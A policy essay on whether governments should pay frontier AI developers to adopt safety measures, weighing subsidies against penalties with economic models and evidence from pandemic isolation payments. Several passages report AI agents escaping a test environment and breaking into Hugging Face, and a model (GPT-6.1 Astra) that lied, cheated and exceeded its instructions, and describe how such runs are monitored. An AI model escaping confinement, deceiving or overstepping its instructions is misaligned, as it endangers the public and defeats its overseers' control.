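# Paying frontier AI developers to adopt safety measures

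## What safety measures cost a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many governments want these companies to adopt safety measures, which are practices that reduce the chance or size of serious harm, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. A measure that works protects people everywhere, most of whom will never be the developer's customers, but the developer alone pays for it. This raises the question of whether the public should pay part of the cost.

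In most industries, governments usually mandate safety measures rather than pay firms to adopt them. A mandate is a legal duty backed by a penalty, and firms treat the expense of complying as part of doing business. The reasons for this approach are partly moral, since the company creates the danger and keeps the profit, and partly practical, since the government would have to fund any payments.

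The case for paying starts from the idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and that the firm therefore leaves out of its decision. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a test costs a developer $10 million and lowers expected harm by $50 million, of which only $2 million would have fallen on the developer. The test would leave society $40 million better off but the developer $8 million worse off, so the developer skips it. A government can mandate the test, or it can make up the $8 million with a conditional payment, which is money or something worth money that a developer receives only if it takes a stated safety measure. To choose between them, a government would want to know, among other things, what real safety measures cost, and there is little public information about that.

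### What each measure uses up

The list of safety measures is fairly settled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found four items in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of each model's risks, and steps to reduce those risks. Nearly all the frameworks also include security, and many include incident reports. Cost figures are much harder to find, and the firmest one from 2026 concerns computing power.

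Testing takes staff to design evaluations and attack the model in search of dangerous behaviour. It also takes computing power to run the model through every trial, and time if the release waits for the results. During 2026 this work expanded from release into training. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that followed, which covers all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the company's stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions. If there is a likely breach of a critical boundary,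 staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model) that it monitors, though the share varies a good deal between workloads. The 20% is a share of monitored inference, not of all the company's computing power. On a fixed stock of chips, every 100 units of monitored work take up 120 units of capacity, so a sixth of that capacity goes to monitoring. This is an example of a safety tax, the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safe. A developer that accepts this tax gets less research out of the same data centre than a rival that does not.

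A developer that hires outside auditors pays their fees and the wages of the employees who give them access and answer their questions. There is no reliable going rate because so few auditors do this work. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, concluded that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists and proposed that government examiners do the work at first. A subsidy for audits would therefore have to pay for training auditors before it could pay for many audits.

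A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them takes money and engineers' time. It also slows research, because the company's own scientists have to work around the security measures. The closest public account is about a related task, keeping models from getting out of the research environment. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped all runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to resume.

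Incident reporting is probably the cheapest measure, since it takes some hours of lawyers' and engineers' time before a deadline. The information a report reveals to regulators, customers and people with a claim for damages may cost the developer far more than writing it.

Safety research uses researchers and computing power that could have gone into making models more capable. Cost figures are also scarce for this measure, though OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to such work in 2023. Published results help other developers too, so safety research has a larger externality than a measure such as securing a company's own servers, and the argument for sharing its cost with the public is stronger.

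### Delay, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Postponing a release is expensive because the developer has by then paid nearly all the model's other costs. OpenAI faced such delays repeatedly in 2026. In June the Trump administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In August OpenAI paused parts of the work on its Astra models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. The August measures included halting reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for customers for two weeks and putting the company's largest planned run on hold, with no date for resuming it.

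On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had planned an October debut, and that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. GPT-6 Astra had come out only that month, and OpenAI gave up a successor that promised a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

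Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model hits an obstacle (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). A model that stops to ask permission finishes fewer jobs alone. The safety tax can therefore include reduced performance as well as chip use, and a company that holds back a release until it gets the balance right also loses time.

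OpenAI published no figure for the cost of the delay, but a hypothetical example shows the scale. If a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week, a four-week delay postpones $200 million of revenue, as much as a great many auditors would cost. Some of that revenue arrives later. OpenAI had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by 17 November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). But customers who moved to a rival in the meantime may not return, and the developer doesn't recover the research lead that an earlier model would have given it.

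That second kind of loss depends on what competitors do. A developer that waits a month may lose a lot of ground if it waits alone, but not much if every developer waits. In April 2025 OpenAI stated in its own rules that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The line drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to pace themselves together, with independent monitoring and regulation. Sunil reported support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown.

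The Astra decision is also an argument against paying. OpenAI held the model back although no statute ordered it to and no government compensated it, so a government that had offered $100 million for the same result would have gained nothing. Such a payment would have had no additionality, which is the share of paid-for behaviour that would not have happened without the payment. If a government gives five developers $10 million each to commission an outside audit, and four of them had already commissioned one, additionality is one in five and the government has spent $50 million on one new audit.

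OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay the model, because one that misreports its own work is a poor product, apart from any danger to others. But a single decision made under heavy scrutiny is weak evidence of what the company will do next time. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under new pressure over misuse of its models. OpenAI might choose differently under less scrutiny and with a rival about to overtake it.

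### What the law already requires

Additionality also depends on the law, because paying developers to do what the law already requires can at most improve compliance. As of December 2026, frontier developers' legal duties come mainly from California and the European Union, and New York is about to add its own. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) listed its main duties: developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Incident reports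 are due within 15 days, and within 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which pay up to $1 million per violation. Breaking their own published framework counts as a violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An earlier draft had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

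New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has been enacted and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act. The penalties first proposed were also higher in New York, at $10 million and $30 million according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

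The European Union has stronger enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). CSIS judged that the European regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any current American state law.

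A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a large developer. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, or less than half an hour of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. Of the three regimes, only the European one can fine a large developer an amount comparable to the cost of postponing a release.

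Many safety measures remain voluntary. The state laws require developers to publish a framework, but ARI observed that they do not ensure the framework is adequate. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own promises, it also has an incentive to promise less. Outside audits are optional in California and New York, where developers need only disclose whether and to what extent they used them, and the EU AI Act does not require them either. An Illinois bill, S.B. 315, makes them compulsory. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release, though CSIS found that five big developers had signed testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

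None of the three laws sets a budget for safety research, and the state laws impose no general duty to postpone a release beyond what a developer has written into its own framework. In practice, the pressure to wait has come from elsewhere. ARI complained that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", which gives developers a reason to delay but no way to know what would end the delay. Companies also follow rules of their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers what Californian and European law require, and the company keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. A payment can change a developer's behaviour most in those further practices and in audits, research and delay.

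### Three kinds of reward

Developers have begun to ask, vaguely, for something like this. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "government interventions that shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capability. The phrase could mean fines as well as grants, and the company left its concrete proposals for later. Governments have three main things to offer.

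The most familiar way to pay developers for safety measures is with public money, through grants, tax credits, or contracts that go only to developers who meet a safety condition. This suits costs that are billed or paid as salaries, such as audits and security engineering. It is poorly suited to compensating developers for delaying a release, because the sums are so large and only the developer knows when it would have released the model anyway.

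A government can also give developers who take a stated measure free or cheap time on publicly funded chips, or priority in the queue for them. Monitoring and safety research use computing power, so this support directly supplies what they need. But a company given chips for safety work could move its own chips to something else.

Liability relief, the third, fully or partly limits a developer's legal responsibility for harm in exchange for safety practices. It requires no government spending at the outset, which makes it attractive to legislators, but if harm occurs, victims or taxpayers may bear part of the loss. It also carries the most serious risk of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. A developer whose damages are capped has less to gain from another week of testing once the likely harm exceeds the cap, and governments worry most about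 very large harms from frontier models.

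## How payments, penalties and mandates change a firm's choice

Grants, free computing time and liability relief make a safety measure cheaper for a developer relative to skipping it, while a penalty makes skipping it more expensive, so a single inequality describes both.

### The compliance condition

Let c be what a safety measure costs the developer. A developer that takes the measure pays c and receives the conditional payment, s, so it ends up with s − c. A developer that skips it gets no payment and faces a penalty F with probability q, the chance of being caught and made to pay. On average, skipping costs it qF. If the developer cares only about expected profit, it takes the measure when s − c is at least −qF, which rearranges to:

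c ≤ qF + s

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, derive the two halves of this condition separately. When there is only a penalty, people comply if doing so costs them no more than the expected penalty, and when there is only a reward, they comply if the cost is no more than the expected reward. In this simple setting, a dollar of expected penalty has the same effect as a dollar of expected reward.

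California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation gives a real value for F. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue for it. q is harder to estimate, because someone has to notice the violation, the Attorney General has to sue, and the suit has to succeed. Outsiders can help detect violations. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its latest coding model, which OpenAI disputed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. If q were one half, the expected penalty would be at most $500,000 per violation. That could well persuade a developer to file an incident report, but it would have little effect on whether the developer postpones a release.

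The condition works only if c is a net cost, after subtracting the losses that the measure spares the developer. A developer that skips a measure may lose customers after an accident, face resignations among staff who wanted the measure, or suffer part of the harm itself, and each of these reduces c. The test in the previous section cost $10 million but spared the developer $2 million of harm, so its c was $8 million. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra although no statute required it and no one offered to pay, so it must have judged that c was zero or less. Competition raises c, because a delay is more expensive when a rival is close behind. The condition also assumes that a developer does the work with the same care whether or not someone pays for it.

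### Three developers and one rule

Suppose a government wants three developers to carry out a thorough security overhaul, which would cost Developer A $40 million, Developer B $80 million and Developer C $140 million (all figures here are invented). The government could threaten to fine any developer that doesn't do the work $120 million. With a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be $60 million. The government could also offer $90 million to each developer that does the work, either instead of the fine or alongside it.

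| Policy | Who complies | Payments | Expected fines collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty of $60m | A | none | $120m |
| Payment of $90m | A and B | $180m | none |
| Both | A, B and C | $270m | none |

The combined policy pays developers $270 million and gets two more of them to comply than the penalty alone would, which works out to $135 million for each additional developer. A third of the money, $90 million, goes to A, which would have complied anyway. The government also loses the $120 million in fines it could have expected from B and C, so its budget is $390 million worse off than under the penalty alone.

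Much of what B and C receive is unnecessary too. With the penalty in place, B needed only another $20 million to make compliance worthwhile, and C needed $80 million. Payments of exactly those amounts would have cost $100 million. The remaining $170 million is extra profit for the three companies.

Most of the cost of a uniform payment comes from getting developer C to comply. With the penalty in place, a uniform payment of $20 million would get B to comply, at a total cost of $40 million because A would collect it too. To get C to comply as well, the government would have to raise the payment to $80 million for all three, at a total cost of $240 million. C's compliance would add $200 million to the cost, even though C needs only $80 million to comply.

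An expected penalty of $140 million would also get all three to comply, and the government would pay no subsidies and collect no fines. If a violator had a one-in-two chance of having to pay, the fine would need to be $280 million, hundreds of times California's maximum. The European Union, which caps fines at 3% of turnover, could impose that on any developer with turnover above about $9.3 billion. In this example, the government therefore needs to pay developers only if it can't raise F or q enough. Sometimes it can't, because legislators may not agree to a higher fine and a company can't pay more than it has. California and New York both settled for lower maximum fines than their legislators first proposed.

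### Taxes, subsidies and the number of firms

Economists worked out much of this theory for pollution. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Pigou distinguished between an investment's return to the investor and its return to society. A factory owner who pays to prevent smoke spares the neighbours damaged buildings and bigger laundry bills, but can't charge them for it. Makers of alcoholic drinks, by contrast, leave the public to pay for extra police and prisons. Pigou argued that the state could close such gaps with "bounties and taxes", subsidising activities that benefit third parties and taxing those that harm them.

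A government could subsidize a safety measure such as testing a model, because it serves the public, or tax the release of untested models, because it puts the public at risk. Economists have shown that the two approaches give a firm the same incentive at the margin. In an example from *Environmental Economics* (Cropper and Oates, 1992), a government can tax sulphur emissions at 10 cents a pound or pay a plant 10 cents for every pound it cuts. Either way, emitting another pound costs the plant 10 cents, as a tax or a lost subsidy.

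The two policies leave the plant with different profits, though. If the plant cuts its emissions from 1,000 pounds to 600, it pays $60 under the tax and receives $40 under the subsidy. The $100 difference is the same however much the plant cuts, so it affects whether the plant is worth running but not how much it cuts. Subsidies therefore attract new firms and keep weak ones in business, while taxes drive some firms out.

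William Baumol and Wallace Oates developed this into the classic objection to subsidies, that each firm may pollute less while the industry as a whole pollutes more. Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains the mechanism for the simplest case, in which firms can pollute less only by producing less. Firms profit by cutting production to collect the subsidy, and the profit attracts new firms until competition has removed it. By then the product is cheaper than before the subsidy, customers buy more of it, and total emissions are higher. For example, if ten factories emit 10 tonnes each, a subsidy might reduce that to 8 tonnes each but attract four more factories, raising the total from 100 tonnes to 112.

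This doesn't always happen. Kohn describes models in which total emissions fall because production becomes cleaner as firms shrink, because new entrants bid up the cost of scarce managers, or because firms can install equipment that removes pollution.

Paying firms to reduce the harm they cause also raises a moral objection. Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, wrote that a polluter's request for public money may seem uncomfortably like a robber asking his victims to pay him to go straight. They thought some requests were fair, such as one from a factory that was built far from any town but was later surrounded by one. A frontier developer can't easily make that argument, since it creates the risk by building the model.

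### Does the objection hold for a few very large developers?

The entry argument looks weak for frontier AI. It depends on many small firms being able to join the market, but training frontier models requires billions of dollars' worth of chips and data centres. A $90 million payment for a security overhaul would cover little of that. New entrants would also bid up the price of chips and the pay of experienced researchers, much as the extra firms in Kohn's account bid up the cost of managers.

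Entry could matter more just above an eligibility threshold. If every developer above a certain size qualifies for payment, a smaller company might train a model just large enough to qualify. Cropper and Oates describe the economist Gene Mumy's remedy, which combines a tax on emissions above a baseline with a subsidy for cuts below it. Only existing firms have a right to the subsidy, and they keep it even if they leave the industry, so the subsidy gives no firm a reason to enter or stay. In AI, the government would have to keep paying a company that had stopped training models. That would be hard to defend in public, though it might be worth the money if the aim is to reduce risk.

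Expansion by existing developers is a bigger concern, and whether it happens depends on how the government pays. A fixed sum for one audit doesn't change the cost of the next training run. A developer that can easily raise money from investors would probably train the same models with or without the payment, while one short of cash might use the money it saved to catch up with its rivals.

A payment that grows with a firm's activity may encourage more of that activity. *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax* (Fullerton and Mohr, 2002) examined three earlier proposals to subsidise a visible method of reducing pollution. The subsidies reduced the damage from each unit of output, but they also made production cheaper, so firms might produce more. In all three cases, adding a tax on output made society better off.

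This could apply to AI. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If a mandate makes the developer pay for monitoring, the developer pays for all 120 units of computing power needed to do 100 units of work. If the government pays for 20 of those units, the developer pays for 100, as it would with no monitoring, so it will probably do more runs than under the mandate. If the monitors miss a fixed share of dangerous incidents, more runs mean more missed incidents. The equivalent of Fullerton and Mohr's output tax would be a charge on training or running models. Without such a charge, monitoring could still reduce total risk, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces risk per run.

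### Hidden costs and overpayment

The government in the three-developer example could have saved $170 million if it had known each developer's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call this overpayment an information rent, meaning profit that people earn because the payer can't see what compliance costs them. Those who can comply most cheaply earn the most. Payments tailored to each developer would remove the rent, but A would then have a strong incentive to claim that its overhaul cost $140 million. A regulator can compare such claims when it oversees hundreds of similar firms, but it can learn little by comparing three developers whose systems differ.

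If the government underestimates the payment needed, it can overpay some firms and still fail to persuade others. With the $60 million expected penalty in place, a payment of $50 million would give A $50 million it didn't need and B $30 million more than it needed, and C would still refuse.

A government that lacks information may mandate something that isn't worth its cost. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give the example of an act that is worth $100 to society and costs one person $90 and another $110. A well-informed government would want only the first person to do it. Similarly, if C's overhaul prevented less than $140 million of harm, getting C to carry it out would be a mistake, whether through a penalty or a payment.

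Rewards have an advantage when the government doesn't know what it can reasonably expect of each party, as De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013) argued in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*. They also favour rewards when the law asks much more of some people than of others, because penalties would make the people with the heavier burden poorer. Safety research fits the first case well. A legislature can order a developer to spend money on research or offer a prize for a discovery, but it can't sensibly fine the developer for failing to make one. Incident reports and routine security checks are much easier to specify, so the argument for paying for them is weaker.

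Inspection errors weaken both penalties and payments. In Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's formula, the incentive shrinks by a fraction equal to the chance of failing a developer that complied plus the chance of passing one that did not. If each kind of error occurs 10% of the time, the combined incentive in the example falls from $150 million to $120 million, and C no longer complies.

Errors matter even more when firms can leave. A developer could withhold a model from a country, or stop training models large enough to fall under its law. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) works through a case in which the regulator judges wrongly a quarter of the time. Put in dollars, the example could describe firms that each earn $50 million from taking part in a market and whose compliance costs range from nothing to $100 million. With a $100 million penalty,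 a firm that complies expects to lose $25 million to mistaken fines, so it stays only if compliance costs it less than $25 million. If the regulator doubles the penalty, mistaken fines cost a complying firm $50 million on average, and all these firms leave. More profitable firms stay, and more of them comply, but total compliance falls if they make up less than a third of all firms.

Payments have the opposite weakness. A large payment with poor inspection can attract the firms a government least wants. If the regulator replaces the $100 million penalty with an equal payment, all the less profitable firms take part, but half of them break the rule and collect the payment whenever an inspector passes them by mistake.

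### The cost of public money

Once the government has set up enforcement, a penalty that works costs little because it never has to be imposed, while a payment that works has to be paid every time. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that a single credible threat can sometimes restrain many people, since each person who gives in leaves the threat available for the next. An attorney general with the budget for one big lawsuit might deter several developers in this way, while $90 million set aside for payments is gone once one developer has earned it. This advantage grows with the number of people under threat, but it disappears if they can agree to disobey together, which a handful of developers could do more easily than a large population.

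The payment is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, so it doesn't in itself make society poorer. But the taxes that fund it discourage some work and investment. Suppose each dollar of tax revenue costs the economy an additional 30 cents (another invented figure). The combined policy left the government's budget $390 million worse off than the penalty alone, so replacing that money would cost the economy another $117 million. The overhauls at B and C also use $220 million of staff time and equipment, so the policy would be worthwhile if they prevented more than $337 million of harm. If a penalty were large enough to make both developers carry out the overhauls, the government would lose the $120 million it had expected in fines, and replacing that money would cost the economy $36 million. Such a penalty would be worthwhile if the overhauls prevented more than $256 million of harm, leaving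 aside the cost of enforcing it.

### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

Companies that build products on a model can also invest in its safety, a possibility left out of the discussion so far. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

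The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much further training to add, and competes with the other firms for customers. Tsoy measures training in data points. If the provider uses n points and a firm adds k of its own, the firm's total safety level is:

N = k + n^ρ

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. Each unit the firm produces then costs it:

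a + b/N^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and β measures how quickly training helps. If a data point costs the firm λ, the firm keeps adding data until one more point saves it exactly λ. Its target safety level is:

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs.

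Fines for accidents raise b. Subsidies lower λ or the provider's own cost per data point. A mandate sets a minimum for N if it applies to the finished product, or for n if the regulator audits the provider's model. Because b and λ appear only as a ratio, a fine that doubles b and a subsidy that halves λ raise the target by the same amount, about 41% when β is 1. This equivalence is an old result about taxes and subsidies, as is their different effect on profits. Fines and binding minimums reduce the companies' profits, while subsidies raise them at public expense. If the minimum is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

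None of these policies reduces total safety investment in Tsoy's model. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of investment costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

A subsidy to the provider, however, can fail to raise safety. Suppose a firm's safety target is 100, with 30 coming from the provider's training and 70 from the firm's own. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 50, the firm cuts its own to 50, and the product is no safer. As long as firms are still paying for their own training, only a subsidy to the firms raises the total. A subsidy to the provider raises it only after the provider has done so much that the firms have stopped training. Likewise, an audit requirement for the provider adds nothing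 to the total until it pushes the provider's contribution above the firms' target.

Frontier developers are the providers in this model, so paying them might not improve the kinds of safety it covers. A subsidy could still correct underinvestment. Tsoy found that the provider may invest less than would maximize the industry's total profit, because it keeps only part of the value it creates when it negotiates fees. The government could recover some of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

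Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, that become steadily rarer as developers add training data. The model also assumes that enforcement is perfect and that more safety training never makes a product less useful. It therefore can't show how a payment would affect release delays or the theft of an AI model's weights. In those cases, the firms that use a provider's model might not make the offsetting cuts that render a subsidy to the provider useless. A travel agency can retrain a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't guard the provider's servers, so it has no spending on server security to cut when the government pays the provider to guard them better.

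## Paying people to isolate during epidemics

Most evidence on how well such payments work has to come from other fields, and quarantine is one of the closest. An infected worker who stays at home for ten days loses ten days' wages, while the benefit goes to the colleagues, customers and relatives who don't catch the disease. *Improving adherence to ‘test, trace and isolate’*, a paper on the British system, describes isolation as largely an act of altruism that brings the infected person no immediate benefit. A developer that pays for a safety test is in a similar position, because the benefit goes largely to other people.

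The compliance condition from the previous section applies here too. For a worker, c is the lost pay plus the boredom and inconvenience of staying in, less any satisfaction from protecting others. Sick pay or a grant is s, and a fine for going out is F. If a worker loses £900 in wages over ten days at home and nothing else matters, a £500 grant leaves them £400 short, so they would isolate only if the expected fine were at least £400.

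### Two surveys in Israel

In the last week of February 2020, Israel had five confirmed cases of COVID-19 and more than 5,000 people in home quarantine. Bodas and Peleg surveyed 563 adults through an online panel that week for *Income assurances are a crucial factor in determining public compliance with self-isolation* (2020). They asked respondents whether they would stay in quarantine at a medical official's request, first if the state compensated them for lost wages and then if it didn't. The share who said yes fell from 94% with compensation to less than 57% without it.

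Most people who changed their answer became unsure rather than refusing. Refusals rose from 0.7% to about 11%, while roughly a third of the sample answered "maybe" or "don't know".

Bodas and Peleg repeated the survey in the third week of March with a new sample of 511 adults. By then Israel had 677 confirmed cases and about 60,000 people in quarantine. The share who would isolate with compensation barely changed, at 95.5%, but the share who would isolate without it rose to 71.4%, which narrowed the gap from 37 percentage points to 24.

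Between February and March, people became more worried, and the share with high trust in the health ministry's instructions rose from 53% to 75%. Worried and trusting respondents were more likely to say they would isolate unpaid. But after adjusting for worry, trust and other traits, Bodas and Peleg found that the odds of agreeing to unpaid isolation were still about 54% higher in March than in February.

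These answers allow a rough estimate of additionality, assuming the state had paid everyone who agreed to isolate and they all earned the same wage. In February, about 40% of the money would have gone to people whose decision it changed, so each additional person in quarantine would have cost the state about two and a half times one person's lost wages. In March, additionality would have been about 25%, and each additional person would have cost four times the lost wages. Some of the unsure respondents would probably have isolated anyway, so the real additionality may have been lower.

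The surveys measure intentions, and only about a quarter of the people invited took part. The design may also have exaggerated the effect of money, because each respondent answered the paid version first and the unpaid version straight afterwards. Asking the two back to back draws attention to the payment and lets people signal that they expect compensation.

### What people in Britain did

In British surveys, far fewer people isolated than said they would. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 surveys of about 2,000 participants each, from March 2020 to January 2021. Around 70% of people without symptoms said they would not leave home if they developed them. Among people who had symptoms, only 20.2% had stayed in since the symptoms began. This figure understates adherence, because it excludes people who stayed in for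 their full isolation period and went out afterwards. From late October 2020, the surveys also recorded when people first went out, and by that measure 42.5% isolated for the full ten days.

Other estimates vary widely. *Understanding adherence to self-isolation in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* covered 250 people in England whom health officials had advised to isolate in early 2020. Of these, 63% never left home, 20% went out only for things like exercise or walking a dog, and 16% went out for reasons that involved more contact with others. By a strict measure, more than a third broke isolation, but fewer than half of those took much of a risk with other people's health. In March 2021, when the government began 16 local pilots to support isolation, official estimates ranged from 30% to 50%. *Preface by Professor Dame Theresa Marteau* attributed this imprecision to the lack of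 a standard measure.

It is also unclear how much a lack of money contributed to people breaking isolation. In the surveys that Smith and colleagues analysed, 15.8% of people who broke isolation gave going to work as a reason, but 21.5% had gone out for groceries or to a pharmacy. A wage payment does little for someone who has no food in the house. People in greater financial hardship were less likely to isolate fully, and the odds fell 9% for each point on a hardship scale from 3 to 15. This association almost disappeared when Smith and colleagues used the fairer ten-day measure, which was available for only 1,102 responses.

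### The £500 payment

In mid-September 2020, SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists advising the British government, estimated in *The impact of financial and other targeted support on rates of self-isolation* that fewer than 20% of people were isolating fully, and judged that financial support would probably raise the rate. On 28 September, England began offering £500 to low-income workers who had to isolate.

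Watford Borough Council's *Financial support for Test and Trace* lists the main conditions for payment. Applicants had to have been told to isolate by NHS Test and Trace, the contact-tracing service, or be caring for a child who had been. They also had to be in work, unable to work from home, about to lose income and receiving a benefit such as Universal Credit. Councils could also make discretionary payments to people who did not receive benefits but could show hardship, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Summary of key features of self-isolation payment schemes* (2025).

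Richard Machin, a social security specialist at Nottingham Trent University, reviewed the schemes in all four UK nations and gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). An earlier pilot in Lancashire had offered £13 a day, and only 12 or 13 people claimed it. The Treasury calculated that £500 over 14 days came to £35.71 a day, or 82% of the National Living Wage. England paid about £285 million to 570,000 claimants. Wales paid £70 million to 111,000, more than three times as many claimants per head.

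Many people who might have qualified in England never got the money. The New Statesman reported that in a poll by the Trades Union Congress, only 21% of workers and 16% of low-paid workers had heard of the scheme. The unions' freedom of information requests showed that councils rejected two-thirds of applications on average. Machin told the inquiry that 25% to 30% of local authorities ran out of funds early on, and that payments could take more than four weeks to arrive when demand was high. By then the isolation period was long over, and some people would have kept working because they couldn't wait for the money.

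Nobody seems to have shown that the payment made more people isolate. England introduced fines for breaking isolation on the same day as the payment, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Wales came closest to a useful test when it raised its payment from £500 to £750 in August 2021. More than half of the recipients who took part in a Welsh study said they had lost income by isolating on £500, compared with just under a quarter on £750. But when the inquiry's chair asked Machin for hard evidence that the increase had improved adherence, he replied, "Not that I've seen, no". He still thought it clear that people were more likely to isolate when more of their earnings were replaced.

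The payment may also have made people more willing to take a test. Someone who can't afford to isolate has a reason not to find out that they are infected. The review *Decision to self-isolate during the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK* found that the prospect of losing income discouraged people from reporting positive results. The official evaluation, the Joint Biosecurity Centre's *Improving testing and self-isolation adherence in low-income groups* (2023), examined the payment's effect on how many people took tests.

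Penalties could have the opposite effect. *Engagement and adherence trade-offs for SARS-CoV-2 contact tracing*, a modelling paper that the government considered before it introduced the fines, found that outbreaks would become harder to control if penalties kept more people at home but made fewer people report their symptoms. The drop in reporting was an assumption, though, and the paper predicted that nobody would be able to test it afterwards because other restrictions were changing too fast.

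Dido Harding, who ran NHS Test and Trace, is more confident that money would have helped. She told the inquiry that fewer people would have been infected or died if the government had spent more on helping people to isolate, according to BBC News' *Cash to isolate 'would have cut Covid deaths'*. In November 2026, the inquiry published its finding that insufficient financial and practical support had hindered compliance, as Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on hardship, but it isn't an estimate of how much an extra £100 would have increased isolation.

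### Emergency sick leave in the United States

American researchers had a better opportunity to measure an effect. In March 2020 Congress created up to two weeks of leave for COVID-related reasons, paid at all or part of a worker's usual wages, at private firms with fewer than 500 employees. The right expired at the end of the year (*Health care utilization following the adoption of U.S. paid sick leave mandates*). In *Fitting the Bill*, Byker, Patel and Smith (2025) call it an unprecedented expansion of the American safety net. Some states already had their own sick-leave laws, so the federal law changed much more in some places than in others.

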